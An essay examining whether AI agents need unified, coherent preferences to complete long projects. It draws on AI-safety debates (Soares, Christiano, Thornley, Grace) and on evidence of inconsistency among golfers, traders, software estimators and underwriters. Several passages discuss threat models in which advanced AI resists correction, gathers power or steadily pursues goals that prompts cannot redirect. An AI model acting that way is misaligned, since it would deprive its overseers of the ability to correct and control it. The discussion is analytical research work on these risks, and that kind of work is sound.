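# Whether reliable long projects need unified preferences: the evidence from human professionals and organizations

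## The argument and the terms it rests on

Writers on AI risk disagree about what an AI agent must be like to finish long, difficult projects. In this debate, an AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and takes many steps towards a task someone gave it. On one view, an agent that can do months of hard work must steadily want things, and perhaps all its choices must follow from one consistent set of preferences. Many arguments that advanced AI would resist correction or gather power assume an agent of this kind. If long projects require such an agent, companies that want those projects done will end up building it.

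Others reply that engineers, architects, software teams and construction firms finish projects that run for months or years, although their preferences are often inconsistent and in conflict. Habits, deadlines, checklists, handoffs and supervisors seem to compensate for this. People usually offer this reply in passing, and it combines several claims, each of which could be false. Psychology, economics, organization studies and medicine have evidence on most of these claims, though the researchers mostly did not have AI in mind.

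### Soares's claim and the replies to it

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), the AI safety researcher Nate Soares started by observing that the AI of the time did badly at novel large-scale engineering and at writing a long series of books with a lot of foreshadowing. He also observed that it showed little behavior that looked like wanting, and he called these "more-or-less the same fact".

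An AI "wants" an outcome, in the behaviorist sense used here, if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever goes on inside it. People wouldn't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but they might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. Wanting in this sense comes in degrees, and a chess program has some of it because it steers towards checkmate however its opponent moves.

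Soares ties success at long tasks to wanting because long tasks take place in a large world where obstacles keep coming up. An agent that turns to something new at each obstacle will rarely reach its original goal. To reach it, the agent must have some way of returning to the same target after every surprise, which is roughly how wanting is defined. Soares admits that the connection feels almost tautological.

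A good plan drawn up at the start can't replace this turning back. In an earlier comment, Soares used the example of biological experiments. A full plan would have to list what to do after every possible result, and then after every result of those further experiments, and the list would soon be too long for any memory to hold. The right response to a surprising result is often to rethink the problem. A planner would have to do that rethinking in advance, even for results that never occur, so something has to do it as the results arrive instead.

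A little experimental evidence relates to this reasoning. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) proposes that an agent needs persistence and adaptability before it can do long tasks on its own, and tests models for these abilities on small artificial exercises. Scores on a simple adaptability exercise, borrowed from developmental psychology, correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs. The correlation fits Soares's account, but general competence could also drive both scores, since models that are better at one thing tend to be better at most things.

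Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied under Soares's post that being good at reaching goals is different from having one. If a system can work out which action would bring about the most X, and does just as well when asked about Y, it has a general skill at figuring out what leads to what, and the person asking supplies the goal. Language models could already propose ways around obstacles to whatever goal a prompt named. Christiano argued that the worry about AI depends on a stronger kind of wanting, one that people cannot redirect by changing the prompt, and that success at long tasks does not establish it. He did expect more powerful systems to want things, but because a system that earns reward in training across a great many situations may come to pursue reward, or something that usually goes with it. He saw no special connection between that tendency and long tasks.

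A defender of Soares answered that a system that wants whatever its prompt names would be very safe but would still want things. On this view, whether people can see and control those wants is a separate question.

Another commenter extended Christiano's point, arguing that the failure of advance plans does not show that the system itself must hold on to the goal, because one can ask it again at each step which action would now be best. The commenter imagined an AI working on a six-month objective while a human reviews its actions an hour at a time, rating them by how well they seem to serve the objective. Such an AI might come to care about the reviewer's opinion of the next hour and about nothing six months away. The commenter thought that people can generally build systems that reach long-run goals even when the parts doing the work have no long-run goal. This seemed common in corporations,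 where a manager with longer views keeps directing a short-sighted employee to the next task. The commenter granted that this arrangement might reduce performance, and someone else objected that employees do want something, which is to satisfy their bosses.

The argument from human professionals grew out of the corporation example, which also shows that the two sides were discussing quite different properties. Soares's definition does not mention a single, unified set of preferences, and he allows that an AI can be partly goal-oriented. A later review of Soares's post accepted that skill at long tasks and wanting go together. It added that an AI, like a person, could want both to finish a long task and to act with integrity, and could put integrity first when the two conflict.

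### Consistent, unified, and steady on one project

Three notions are easy to run together here, and the evidence bears on them differently.

*Consistent preferences* are a ranking of options that contains no cycles and does not change with the wording of the question, the method of eliciting the ranking, or the mere passage of time. A manager's preferences are inconsistent if she approves a plan when told it has a 90 percent chance of success but rejects it when told it has a 10 percent chance of failure. A writer's are inconsistent if on Monday he prefers to write a chapter on Friday rather than Saturday, but on Friday he prefers Saturday, though nothing else has changed.

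A person, organization or AI system has *unified preferences* if one consistent ranking governs its choices in every task. If a firm's sales department always prefers an early release to a polished one, and its engineers always prefer the polished one, each department is consistent but the firm does not have unified preferences. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* (2023), a forum post, calls nearly the same property *strong coherence*. A system has it if its decisions look like picking whatever action maximizes the expected value of one fixed utility function, which scores states of the world. The post denies that humans or any other animals have this property.

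*Project-level consistency* means steadily pursuing one project's goal while the project lasts, whatever the worker prefers elsewhere. A site manager who gets a hospital built over two years has shown it, even if she cannot keep to a diet and answers the same survey question differently when it is reworded.

Unified preferences do not guarantee project-level consistency, so that consistency is not simply a lesser degree of unity. An agent with one perfect ranking of everything would abandon a half-built hospital as soon as an option it ranked higher became available. People who hire others for long projects often want a worker who would stay.

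Soares's reason supports project-level consistency. A project fails if its target changes with every obstacle, whether one person or a whole firm is doing the work. Showing that the project also needs unified preferences takes a further argument, usually the money pump argument.

### The engineer who cannot settle on a design

A money pump is a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one, ending up with what it had at the start, minus the fees. *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (Levy 2014) traces the argument to Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) presents it as the story of a professor to whom a dean offers three contracts, A, B and C. The professor prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and pays the dean $20 for each exchange. After three exchanges, the professor holds the original contract and is $60 poorer, and the dean is ready to repeat the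 trades.

The same thing can happen on a project with no dean. Suppose an engineer has twelve weeks to deliver a bracket and has three designs. A is the lightest and weakest, C is the heaviest and strongest, and B lies between them. The difference in strength between neighboring designs is too small for him to care about, so he goes by weight, and he prefers A to B and B to C. Between A and C the difference in strength is large enough to matter, and he prefers C to A. (Gustafsson has a similar case with lumps of sugar in coffee.)

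He starts on A. When someone mentions C, he likes it better and spends a week redoing the drawings. Then he notices that B is lighter than C and nearly as strong, so he spends another week switching to B. Then A looks better to him than B, and he spends a third week switching back. He judged each switch an improvement, but after three weeks he is back at his starting design and has built nothing. Four such rounds use up the twelve weeks.

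A more careful engineer would see that once he held B he would return to A, so leaving C for B would end with A and three weeks lost. If he would rather have C with one week lost, he stops there. Gustafsson grants that foresight blocks this standard pump, but constructs others that it does not block. In one of them, the engineer first chooses whether to spend a week locking in A for good. If he declines, he can take B, and if he declines that too, he can take C. He knows that at the last step he would take C over A, and that he would therefore take B at the step before. So he spends the week locking in A to protect himself from his own later choices, although he could have had A without losing the week by declining everything.

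Suppose a rule prevented anyone from changing the design after the end of week two. The engineer could make at most two switches, from A to C and from C to B, and would have ten weeks left to build B. The rule would cap the loss at two weeks without changing his preferences. In week seven he would still say that A would have been better, and if he were building A he would wish for C.

Gustafsson considers and rejects the defense that a person with cyclic preferences can escape the pump by resolving on a plan and sticking to it. That defense concerns someone who can still switch but chooses not to. A freeze that somebody else enforces removes the option to switch, so the engineer needs no resolve. A client who wants a bracket also cares only whether it will arrive, while Gustafsson asks whether cyclic preferences are rational, and the freeze does not make them so.

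However, the freeze can also block a change that the project needs, as it would if a test in week five showed that B cracks. A *long project* here means work of several weeks or more with many dependent steps, whose plan people must revise as they go. A workable freeze on such a project needs an exception for new information, and somebody who can tell new information from second thoughts. Soares's point about obstacles applies here, and much of the reason to look at the human evidence is to find out whether ordinary structure can handle them.

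### What coherence arguments claim for AI

Some writers on AI safety have drawn a much larger conclusion from money pumps. Their standard of coherence is expected utility theory. An agent satisfies it if there is a function $u$, giving each outcome $o$ a number, such that the agent finds option $X$ at least as good as option $Y$ exactly when

$$\sum_o p_X(o)\,u(o) \;\ge\; \sum_o p_Y(o)\,u(o),$$

where $p_X(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent chooses $X$. An agent whose choices all follow from one such function would have unified preferences in the fullest sense.

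The coherence argument for AI runs as follows. Theorems show that any agent that does not maximize expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies, which leave it worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none. Sufficiently advanced AI will not follow dominated strategies, so it will behave as an expected utility maximizer.

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley reviews the results that people cite and denies that any theorem establishes the opening step. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proves that an agent's preferences fit an expected utility function if and only if they satisfy four axioms, but it does not mention dominated strategies. The complete class theorem does mention them, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, which is a large part of what a coherence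 argument was supposed to prove. Completeness means that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Transitivity means that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.

Thornley challenges completeness, the axiom that an agent must either prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. An agent may instead have a gap in its preferences. Someone who cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album will probably still be unable to choose when a dollar is added to the egg, whereas an indifferent person would take the egg and the dollar. An agent with such a gap might trade the egg for the album, then pay a dollar to trade back. It can avoid this loss by keeping a record of the options it has turned down and never choosing anything worse than one of them. Thornley argues that this policy protects the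 agent from every money pump aimed at its gaps, and that the policy never makes it act against its strict preferences if those are transitive and it can foresee the trades. Such an agent cannot be an expected utility maximizer, but that does not make it exploitable.

Gustafsson would not accept the policy as a defense, because he holds that a choice's rationality depends only on the options still ahead. Thornley replies that what rationality requires is a separate question from what an advanced AI will do, and that such an AI could well keep track of the options it had turned down.

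None of this helps the engineer, because his preferences form a cycle. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, showed why with a small theorem in a comment on Thornley's post. Let $P(x,y)$ be the most that an agent would give up to move from situation $x$ to situation $y$, and suppose that the agent can't be pumped, meaning that no round trip has a positive total. Then if $P(x,y)>0$ and $P(y,z)>0$, $P(z,x)$ must be negative, because otherwise the trip from $x$ to $y$ to $z$ and back would have a positive total. The engineer would give up a week for each of his three moves, so his round trip totals three weeks. Thornley agreed that this is a theorem, but observed that it rules out only cycles. Shah thought the missing conditions were a less serious fault in the literature than Thornley did, but agreed that the case for AI risk cannot rest on coherence theorems alone.

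So preference cycles can cause large losses when an agent keeps getting chances to switch, and this part of the coherence argument holds. But there is no proof that an agent without cycles must have one complete ranking of everything. Even if there were, the resources needed to be coherent would still matter. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites work by Bales arguing that behaving as an expected utility maximizer can take a lot of resources and bring limited benefits, so an agent with limited computing power may do better not behaving this way.

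### The argument in numbered premises

The reply from human professionals can now take a form in which each part is open to testing.

1. Professionals and firms have inconsistent preferences.
2. They complete long projects reliably.
3. Local competence plus structure explains this, and a hidden unity of preference does not.
4. AI agents can have the same competence and structure, and the differences between AI agents and people do not matter here.

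Therefore, reliable long work by AI does not require unified preferences.

*Reliability* means the share of projects that reach their stated goal, regardless of time or budget, so a tunnel that opens two years late still counts. *Local competence* is the ability to do the current step well, given its instructions and materials. *Structure* is whatever guides or checks the work from outside the worker's own preferences. It includes plans, deadlines, checklists, handoffs, review, supervision, contracts and the design freeze.

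Unified preferences must be consistent, so a worker or firm with inconsistent preferences doesn't have unified ones. But the argument needs evidence of inconsistency in experienced people, on matters that bear on their work. If engineers contradict themselves about lottery tickets in a laboratory but never about designs, premise 1 is true but of little use to the argument, because the preferences that govern their projects may be fully consistent.

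The strength of the conclusion depends on how often long projects succeed. If half of them failed to reach their goals, the human record would show that an agent can succeed half the time without unified preferences. A follower of Soares could then attribute the failures to a lack of unity.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Inconsistent workers can finish a project because something else keeps it on course, such as an owner who steadily wants the building and replaces everyone who loses interest. In the engineer's case, somebody wrote the freeze rule and somebody enforces it, but the example doesn't describe what that person is like. To support premise 3, the evidence must show that structure itself improves results, and that it does so without a single steady will behind it.

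Premise 4 applies the argument to AI, and human evidence can support it only indirectly. Some structure may work on people because of human traits. A deadline works because missing it is embarrassing or costs money, and a second reader catches errors because she makes different ones. Two copies of the same model may make the same errors.

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion is consistent with much of what Soares said. A firm that delivers a bridge despite floods, strikes and a bankrupt supplier has achieved one outcome through many obstacles, so by his definition it wanted the bridge. The argument is about the source of that persistence. If it comes from a contract and a plan, a manager can rewrite them and have the same people build a different bridge, which is close to the control Christiano had in mind. If it comes from the worker's own fixed ranking of outcomes, rewriting the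 plan may not redirect the worker.

### A weak conclusion and a strong one

The weak conclusion, just stated, is that unified preferences are not necessary for reliable long work. The strong conclusion is that AI built for long work will not tend towards unified preferences. People easily move from the weak conclusion to the strong one, but the two need different evidence. Good examples of reliable long work without unified preferences are enough to support the weak conclusion. The strong conclusion is a forecast about what training, design and competition will produce, and they could be very likely to produce unified preferences even if the work doesn't require them.

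*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Katja Grace, 2021) gives the best reasons to doubt the strong conclusion. Shah had argued that any behavior fits some utility function, so coherence alone gives no basis for predicting behavior. Even a creature twitching on the ground might value exactly those twitches. Grace replies that what matters is the preferences an agent actually has. In her example, an AI assistant buys a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to $7 to add morning classes, and then accepts a dollar off for using the gym only in the evenings. An observer could invent a preference that explains these choices. But if the assistant just wants a good membership and low spending, it has paid an extra dollar for nothing, and there is a reason to fix the inconsistency.

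Grace describes three ways this sort of pressure can act. The agent may notice the waste and revise its own preferences, its makers or a selection process that rewards success may change them, or more coherent agents may outcompete less coherent ones. The waste can be large. Grace gives the example of a company that goes through three chief executives with different views of everything, expanding into textiles one week and cutting back to the core business the next. Every reversal delays a long project, so a developer who trains agents on long projects has reason to train reversals out.

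It is much less clear how far the pressure goes. Grace says that an incentive for something does not mean it will happen. In a later essay, *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she describes systems that reliably push towards some result without searching for new ways to reach it or making themselves more consistent. A house-tidying machine built from a huge number of if-then rules, for example, would have nothing in it pushing towards greater coherence. She also doubts that buyers want the most coherent agent they can get, since employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. Self-correction can fail too, because an agent with cyclic preferences among four fruits may come to value two of them equally and still have a cycle.

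An agent could also resolve the conflicts it notices among its preferences without unifying them all. A commenter on *Contra "Strong Coherence"* suggested that agents will tend to resolve contradictions among the things they currently care about, but will not want to become utility maximizers across the board, because that would mean overriding some of those things. Another participant pointed out that such agents might still build strongly coherent systems, as people may be doing now.

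The two conclusions are easy to confuse in the current debate. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a reply to arguments in the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that alien drives in AI are a less pressing worry than they think, mainly because people do not need to build AI with long-term consequentialist motivations (roughly, aims about how the distant future turns out). If that is right, developers can choose not to build such AI, but this does not show that they will make that choice, or that training will not produce such motivations anyway.

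Human history also has some bearing on the strong conclusion. People have faced pressure towards coherence for hundreds of thousands of years, as Grace notes, and they still contradict themselves on simple choices between gambles. That suggests the pressure is weak, at least on humans. But its strength depends on how hard it is for an agent to make its preferences coherent. An engineer who keeps changing his mind cannot directly remove the cycle from his preferences, whereas developers can retrain an AI agent.

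## How inconsistent working professionals are, and what it costs them

The argument from human professionals begins with the claim that experienced people have inconsistent preferences about matters in their own field. Much of the evidence people cite for this concerns other kinds of apparent inconsistency.

A software developer's *preferences may be inconsistent*, as when they change with the wording of a choice. If she estimates in March that a task will take ten hours and in April that it will take fifteen, having learned nothing in between, her *judgment varies at random*, though what she wants may not have changed. If she wants both an early release and thorough testing, her *goals conflict*.

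A person with conflicting goals can still have consistent preferences. For example, a developer who wants both fast delivery and thorough testing may know how many days of delay a round of testing is worth to her, and apply that rate everywhere. A person's judgment can also vary randomly while her preferences stay consistent, because she can know what she wants and still misjudge how to get it. So only evidence of inconsistent preferences supports the premise directly.

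Researchers cannot always tell from choices alone which of these is at work. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig adapt a case from the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest takes nothing when one apple is left in the basket, but takes an apple when there are two. His choice between an apple and nothing changes when a second apple is added, which breaks a standard consistency rule. Yet he follows the same policy both times, which is never to take the last apple. To show that someone's preferences are inconsistent, researchers need two situations that do not differ in any way the person has reason to care about.

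### Golfers and par

Professional golf comes close to this. A tournament has 72 holes over four days, and the player with the fewest total strokes wins. Each hole has a *par*, the number of strokes a professional usually needs. Par has no effect on who wins, so a player should take as much care over a putt for a *birdie* (one stroke fewer than par) as over an otherwise identical putt for par.

Pope and Schweitzer (2011), in *Is Tiger Woods Loss Averse?*, tested whether players do. They suspected *loss aversion*, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. Let $x$ be the number of strokes by which a player beats par on a hole. A loss-averse player values the result at

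$$V(x)=\begin{cases} x & \text{if } x\ge 0\\ \lambda x & \text{if } x<0,\end{cases}\qquad \lambda>1.$$

Sinking a birdie putt instead of missing it raises $x$ from 0 to 1, which is worth 1 to the player, while sinking a par putt raises $x$ from −1 to 0, which is worth $\lambda$. The player therefore takes more care over the par putt, although each putt saves one stroke.

Pope and Schweitzer analyzed 2.5 million putts by 421 PGA Tour players between 2004 and 2009. The Tour's lasers recorded where each ball came to rest, to within an inch. From the same distance, players sank birdie putts about 2 to 4 percentage points less often than par putts.

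Learning, rather than inconsistency, can explain some of this gap. A player putting for par has often just putted on the same green, and so has learned how the ball rolls there. Allowing for earlier putts reduced the gap by 20 to 30 percent. The researchers also compared 2,828 pairs of par and birdie putts taken within an inch of each other, on the same hole in the same round. Players sank 88.0 percent of the par putts and 83.5 percent of the birdie putts. When the researchers allowed for what players might learn from watching their approach shots land, the gap fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 percentage points. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but it remained in every check.

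The researchers also found no relation between a player's world ranking and the size of his gap between par and birdie putts, and 94 percent of the players did worse on birdie putts. Tiger Woods, then the best player in the world, said in 2007 that he thought big par putts were more important to make than birdie putts. The gap shrank during a tournament, from 3.8 points in the first round to 2.1 in the fourth. Pope and Schweitzer's explanation is that by the last day players are comparing themselves with their rivals instead of with par. If so, how much care a player takes depends partly on which score he is comparing himself with.

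Pope and Schweitzer estimated that a golfer who putted as well for birdie as for par would save more than one stroke per tournament. For the top 20 players of 2007, one stroke fewer in every tournament would have raised earnings by an average of about $640,000 each, if nobody else's score had changed. That condition matters because prize money depends on rank. A player who putts worse for birdie than for par can stay at the top as long as his rivals do too, which may be why competition has not eliminated the habit.

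Pope and Schweitzer add that players' concentration may be limited, so that they could not putt as well for birdie as they do for par. Even then, if extra care helps less the more a player already takes, he would gain by shifting some from par putts to birdie putts, though less than the estimate suggests.

The golf data are good evidence that practice and high stakes do not remove inconsistent preferences, even at the top of a profession. But a tournament lasts four days and involves no plan whose steps depend on each other, so we can learn little from the data about how much such preferences would hurt a long project.

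### Traders who watch prices

In *Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?*, Haigh and List (2002) expected professional traders' daily experience with gains and losses to protect them from *myopic loss aversion*, which is loss aversion combined with a habit of judging an investment over short periods. Someone with both will dislike a good investment if she checks it often, because she will see many small losses on the way to the eventual gain.

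The experiment compared 54 people from the trading floor of the Chicago Board of Trade with 64 students. In each of nine rounds, participants received 100 units and could bet any part of them on a gamble. They had a one in three chance of winning two and a half times their bet, and otherwise they lost it. One group placed a bet and saw the result each round. The other group set one bet for three rounds at a time and then saw only the combined result.

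The gamble is a good one, with an average gain of a sixth of the bet. But suppose a participant gives losses $\delta$ times the weight of gains. Taken alone, a one-unit bet is worth

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2.5)-\tfrac{2}{3}\delta$$

to her, which is positive only if $\delta$ is below 1.25. Over three rounds, the possible totals are gains of 7.5, 4 and 0.5 and a loss of 3, and their value to her is

$$\tfrac{1}{27}(7.5)+\tfrac{6}{27}(4)+\tfrac{12}{27}(0.5)-\tfrac{8}{27}(3\delta),$$

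which is positive if $\delta$ is below 1.56. A person whose $\delta$ is 1.4 would thus refuse the bet every time someone offered it singly, and accept three of the same bets in a bundle.

Students who saw every result bet 51 units on average, and those who saw combined results bet 62.5. Traders bet 45 and 75, so the way results were shown affected the professionals more than it affected the students. The pattern held when participants then bet their own winnings. Traders who saw combined results bet about 60 percent of their winnings, and those who saw every result bet less than 40 percent.

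This design has some weaknesses. Each person took part under only one arrangement, so Haigh and List inferred the inconsistency from the difference between groups and never observed it in an individual trader. Their "traders" also included clerks and other exchange staff, though these too had years of experience on the floor. And the two arrangements differed in more than feedback, since one group had to commit for three rounds.

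Larson, List and Metcalfe removed this last difficulty in *Can Myopic Loss Aversion Explain the Equity Premium Puzzle?* (2016). They invited professional currency traders to try a new trading platform for two weeks, without telling them it was an experiment. All the traders could buy or sell whenever they liked, but some saw prices change every second and others saw them only every four hours. Those who saw prices less often invested 33 percent more in the risky fund and made 53 percent more profit. The profit figure is less reliable than the investment figure, because the researchers had designed the fund to rise on average and one exceptional week inflated its returns. About a third of those who signed up never logged in. Still, even traders with many years of experience showed the effect.

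However, List had found in earlier studies that certain anomalies disappear or become much weaker among people with experience of real markets, and Haigh and List cite those studies as the reason for their expectation. Those anomalies concerned riskless choices, where people know what they will get from each option. Haigh and List suggest that risky choices may draw on a different mental process, which experience does less to correct. *Myopic Loss Aversion and Investment Decisions* reports that small investors' behavior in a laboratory helps predict their real trades but does not fully account for them.

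Experience removes some inconsistencies and leaves others, so we can't safely infer from traders or golfers what a bridge engineer's preferences are like. My guess is that long projects are less like List's markets than like the cases where inconsistencies persist. A market dealer makes many trades and soon sees how each one turned out, while a project manager makes a few large decisions under considerable risk and may wait a year for the results. She also faces present bias, the extra weight people give to immediate costs and benefits, which matters most when someone has to keep to a plan for weeks.

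### Estimates that change from month to month

Professional judgment varies a great deal, even when preferences are not at issue. For *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-based Estimates of Software Development Effort*, Grimstad and Jørgensen paid seven experienced developers to estimate how many hours they would need for a series of programming tasks. The developers gave their estimates in three sessions about a month apart. Six tasks appeared twice, hidden among 48 that appeared only once.

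The researchers measured the difference between two estimates of the same task as a percentage of the smaller one, so estimates of 10 and 15 hours differ by 50 percent. The median difference was 50 percent and the mean was 71 percent. One developer estimated a task at 80 hours and later at 30, and another estimated the same task at 6 hours and later at 16. Each of the seven developers had at least one task where one estimate was at least double the other. The differences were larger for longer tasks, averaging 93 percent where both estimates exceeded eight hours.

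Some of this variation cancels out when the tasks belong to one project. When the researchers compared the total of each developer's first six estimates with the total of the second six, the difference fell from 50 to 36 percent, which is still large for someone who has to promise a client a delivery date.

Colleagues in insurance also judge the same cases differently. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman described a study of about 50 underwriters at one company in an interview excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019). Each underwriter set premiums for the same realistic cases of insuring financial firms against fraud. For any two underwriters, the researchers divided the difference between their premiums by the average of the two. Nobody at the company had known how much its staff disagreed. Executives expected a figure of about 10 percent,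 but the researchers found 50 percent. Staff who assessed the size of claims differed by 58 percent.

Kahneman later gave slightly different figures in *Noise*, his book with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, the book's median differences are 55 percent for underwriters and 43 percent for claims adjusters. In an example from Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our big problem noise*, one underwriter might ask $9,500 a year for a risk and another might ask $16,700 for the same risk.

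Neither study directly supports the first premise. An estimate of hours is a belief about the world, and a developer can change it without changing what she wants. The underwriting study is even weaker evidence, because two underwriters with consistent but different views would also set different premiums. In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman distinguishes this variation between people from the variation within one person who meets the same problem twice.

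If people finish long projects using estimates as unsteady as these studies found, something must be making up for the errors, and a unified set of preferences could not do it. A developer who wanted only to finish the project on time would still have to guess how long each task would take. Averaging can help, and Kahneman expects the average of twelve underwriters' estimates to be nearly free of random variation, though it would still include any mistake they all share.

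### The missing money pump

According to the money pump argument, professionals with inconsistent preferences should suffer steady losses. Arkes and colleagues searched for evidence of such losses and found 107 articles on money pumps and cyclic preferences. None described anyone repeatedly exploiting a real person this way.

They then turned to *preference reversals*, in which someone chooses one option over another but puts a higher price on the one she turned down. The classic experiments use two bets:

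- The safe bet gives a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and a 1 in 36 chance of losing $1.
- The long shot gives an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and a 25 in 36 chance of losing $1.50.

Both are worth about $3.85 on average. Many people would rather play the safe bet, yet ask a higher price for the long shot.

A trader could exploit this. Suppose someone prefers the safe bet to the long shot but prices the safe bet at $3 and the long shot at $5. The trader sells her the long shot for $5, swaps it for the safe bet, and buys the safe bet back for $3. She has lost $2 and holds neither bet, and the trader can start again. Economists call this kind of riskless profit *arbitrage*.

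Of the 1,036 articles on preference reversals that the search found, only four tested whether people lost money because of them. In one, a third of choices were reversals at first, but that share halved after three rounds of arbitrage and fell below 5 percent after nine. In another, only 2 of 54 participants still made reversals after three rounds. In one group of a third experiment, reversals fell from 55 to 1 after three transactions. In the fourth, people reversed as often as before, but arbitrage reduced the average cost of each reversal by 39 percent.

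Preference reversals are more persistent when nobody exploits them. Repeated auctions and real payments reduced them in several experiments, but Loomes, Starmer and Sugden found no decline over six rounds with real money.

Arkes and colleagues also found almost no research measuring what people lose when the wording of a choice sways them, apart from a few studies of negotiation. They asked the roughly 1,000 members of a mailing list for decision researchers to send examples of incoherence that had left people worse off. Members named ten studies, and Arkes and colleagues thought only one was worth a closer look. Berg, Eckel and Johnson gave more than 800 people 72 problems and found that those whose choices were inconsistent over time, or violated expected utility theory, earned more on average than the rest.

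Arkes and colleagues stress that the lack of evidence of harm from inconsistency does not show that it is harmless. Most of the researchers never looked for harm, perhaps because they thought it was obvious, and studies that looked and found none may have gone unpublished.

The findings partly support and partly weaken the argument from human professionals. People rarely meet a dealer who offers them one trade after another and charges for each, so they can probably keep inconsistent preferences for years without losing much. That helps explain how competent professionals can have them. But when someone did charge people for their inconsistency, most stopped within a few rounds.

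Inconsistency may also set back a long project, even with no dealer to exploit it. The engineer who keeps changing his bracket loses a week with every switch, and after one or two rounds he may learn to stick to a design. Experienced engineers may have learned this long ago, in which case the first premise would be true of lotteries but not of the designs they work on.

How serious this worry is depends on how easily people can see what they lose by being inconsistent. In the experiments, a round took minutes and participants saw their losses at once. On a project, a delay usually has several possible causes, and people can blame a late delivery on the supplier as easily as on their own changes of mind. They should learn more slowly there, though none of these four experiments tested that.

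The same results weaken the inference from human history that pressure towards coherence has little effect on people, because people may have faced very little of it. Developers would apply much more pressure if they penalized an AI agent in training for every reversal that left it worse off. The arbitrage experiments suggest that this could quickly reduce such reversals, at least in the choices that were penalized.

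### Consistency scores and household wealth

Economists can score how consistent a person's choices are without waiting for her to lose money, then compare the score with how well she does in life. The method relies on *revealed preference*. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she likes the first at least as much. If the other basket was strictly cheaper, she reveals that she likes the first more.

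A made-up shopper shows how the scoring works. Her prices change between two months, and each month she spends $40.

| | Meat, per kg | Vegetables, per kg | What she buys | What she spends | Cost of the other month's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | $4 | $2 | 8 kg meat, 4 kg vegetables | $40 | $32 |
| Month 2 | $2 | $4 | 4 kg meat, 8 kg vegetables | $40 | $32 |

In month 1 she could have had the second basket and $8 in change, so she seems to prefer the first. In month 2 she could have had the first basket and $8 in change, so she seems to prefer the second. Assuming that more food and more money are better, no single ranking fits both choices. The *Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference* is the general test for such contradictions, across chains of choices of any length. A set of choices passes if and only if some well-behaved utility function could have produced it.

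Since most people fail somewhere, researchers measure how badly. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, use four scores:

- The *critical cost efficiency index* is the largest fraction of her budgets at which the contradictions disappear. For this shopper it is 0.8, because with $32 to spend the other basket would no longer have left her any change. A score of 1 means no contradictions.
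- The *Houtman-Maks index* is the largest share of her choices that are consistent with each other. Here it is one out of two, or 0.5.
- The *money pump index* is the share of her spending that an arbitrageur could extract. He could buy each basket in the month when it costs $32 and sell it to her in the month when she pays $40, which earns him $16 out of her $80, or 0.2.
- The *minimum cost index* is the cheapest way to remove the contradiction by ignoring some of her revealed preferences. Ignoring either one costs $8 out of $80, or 0.1.

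A good score means only that some utility function fits the choices. A person who always arranges to get the same amount from each of two options will score perfectly, whether or not that is sensible. A bad score doesn't always mean that the person was inconsistent. The shopper may have been buying for guests who loved meat in month 1 and for vegetarians in month 2.

In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) applied this kind of score to a large sample of Dutch households. *Who is rational?* (2011), a blog post on an early version of the paper, gives the number of households as 1,182. Each participant made 25 choices. For each one, a computer drew a budget line at random, and the participant divided tokens between two accounts at the exchange rate set by that line.

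People whose score was one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19 percent more household wealth than people with similar income, education and family structure. In the 2011 version, Choi and colleagues report that the figure hardly changed when they also allowed for past income, willingness to take risks and personality test results.

This is the best evidence here that consistency is useful, but it is only a correlation. Something else could make people careful both in an experiment and with money. The most natural reading is that the score measures a general ability to make good decisions, which wealthier people have used for years.

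Chen and colleagues tested that reading. From 6,144 regular customers of a Chinese supermarket chain who had bought both meat and vegetables in each of 24 consecutive months, they recruited 1,055 for an experiment. Each participant made 22 choices much like those in the Dutch study, dividing tokens between two accounts, one of which would be picked at random to pay out. The researchers then scored each person separately on the experiment and on the shopping.

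People's consistency scores for tokens and for groceries were uncorrelated on all four indices the researchers used.

In another experiment, with 302 customers, people who made consistent choices about risk also tended to be consistent when dividing money between themselves and others and when choosing food, but the correlations were moderate. In supermarket purchases, consistency in one category of goods or one period was only weakly correlated with consistency in another. Chen and colleagues conclude that consistency may be several skills rather than one.

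Noisy measurement may explain part of the missing correlation. Shopping choices were more random than choices in the experiment and were affected by the season, the time of day and discounts, and this noise can hide a real relation. The correlations within the supermarket rose when the researchers made stronger assumptions about shoppers' preferences. But the main result held in their checks, and it fits the contrast between List's markets and the traders, where experience made people consistent about some things and not others.

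This makes the first premise harder to establish from laboratory data. If consistency with tokens does not predict consistency with groceries, then inconsistency about bets is poor evidence of inconsistency about designs, budgets or schedules. The same finding also counts against the idea that successful people have unified preferences, since a person whose choices all came from one consistent ranking would score well in every setting.

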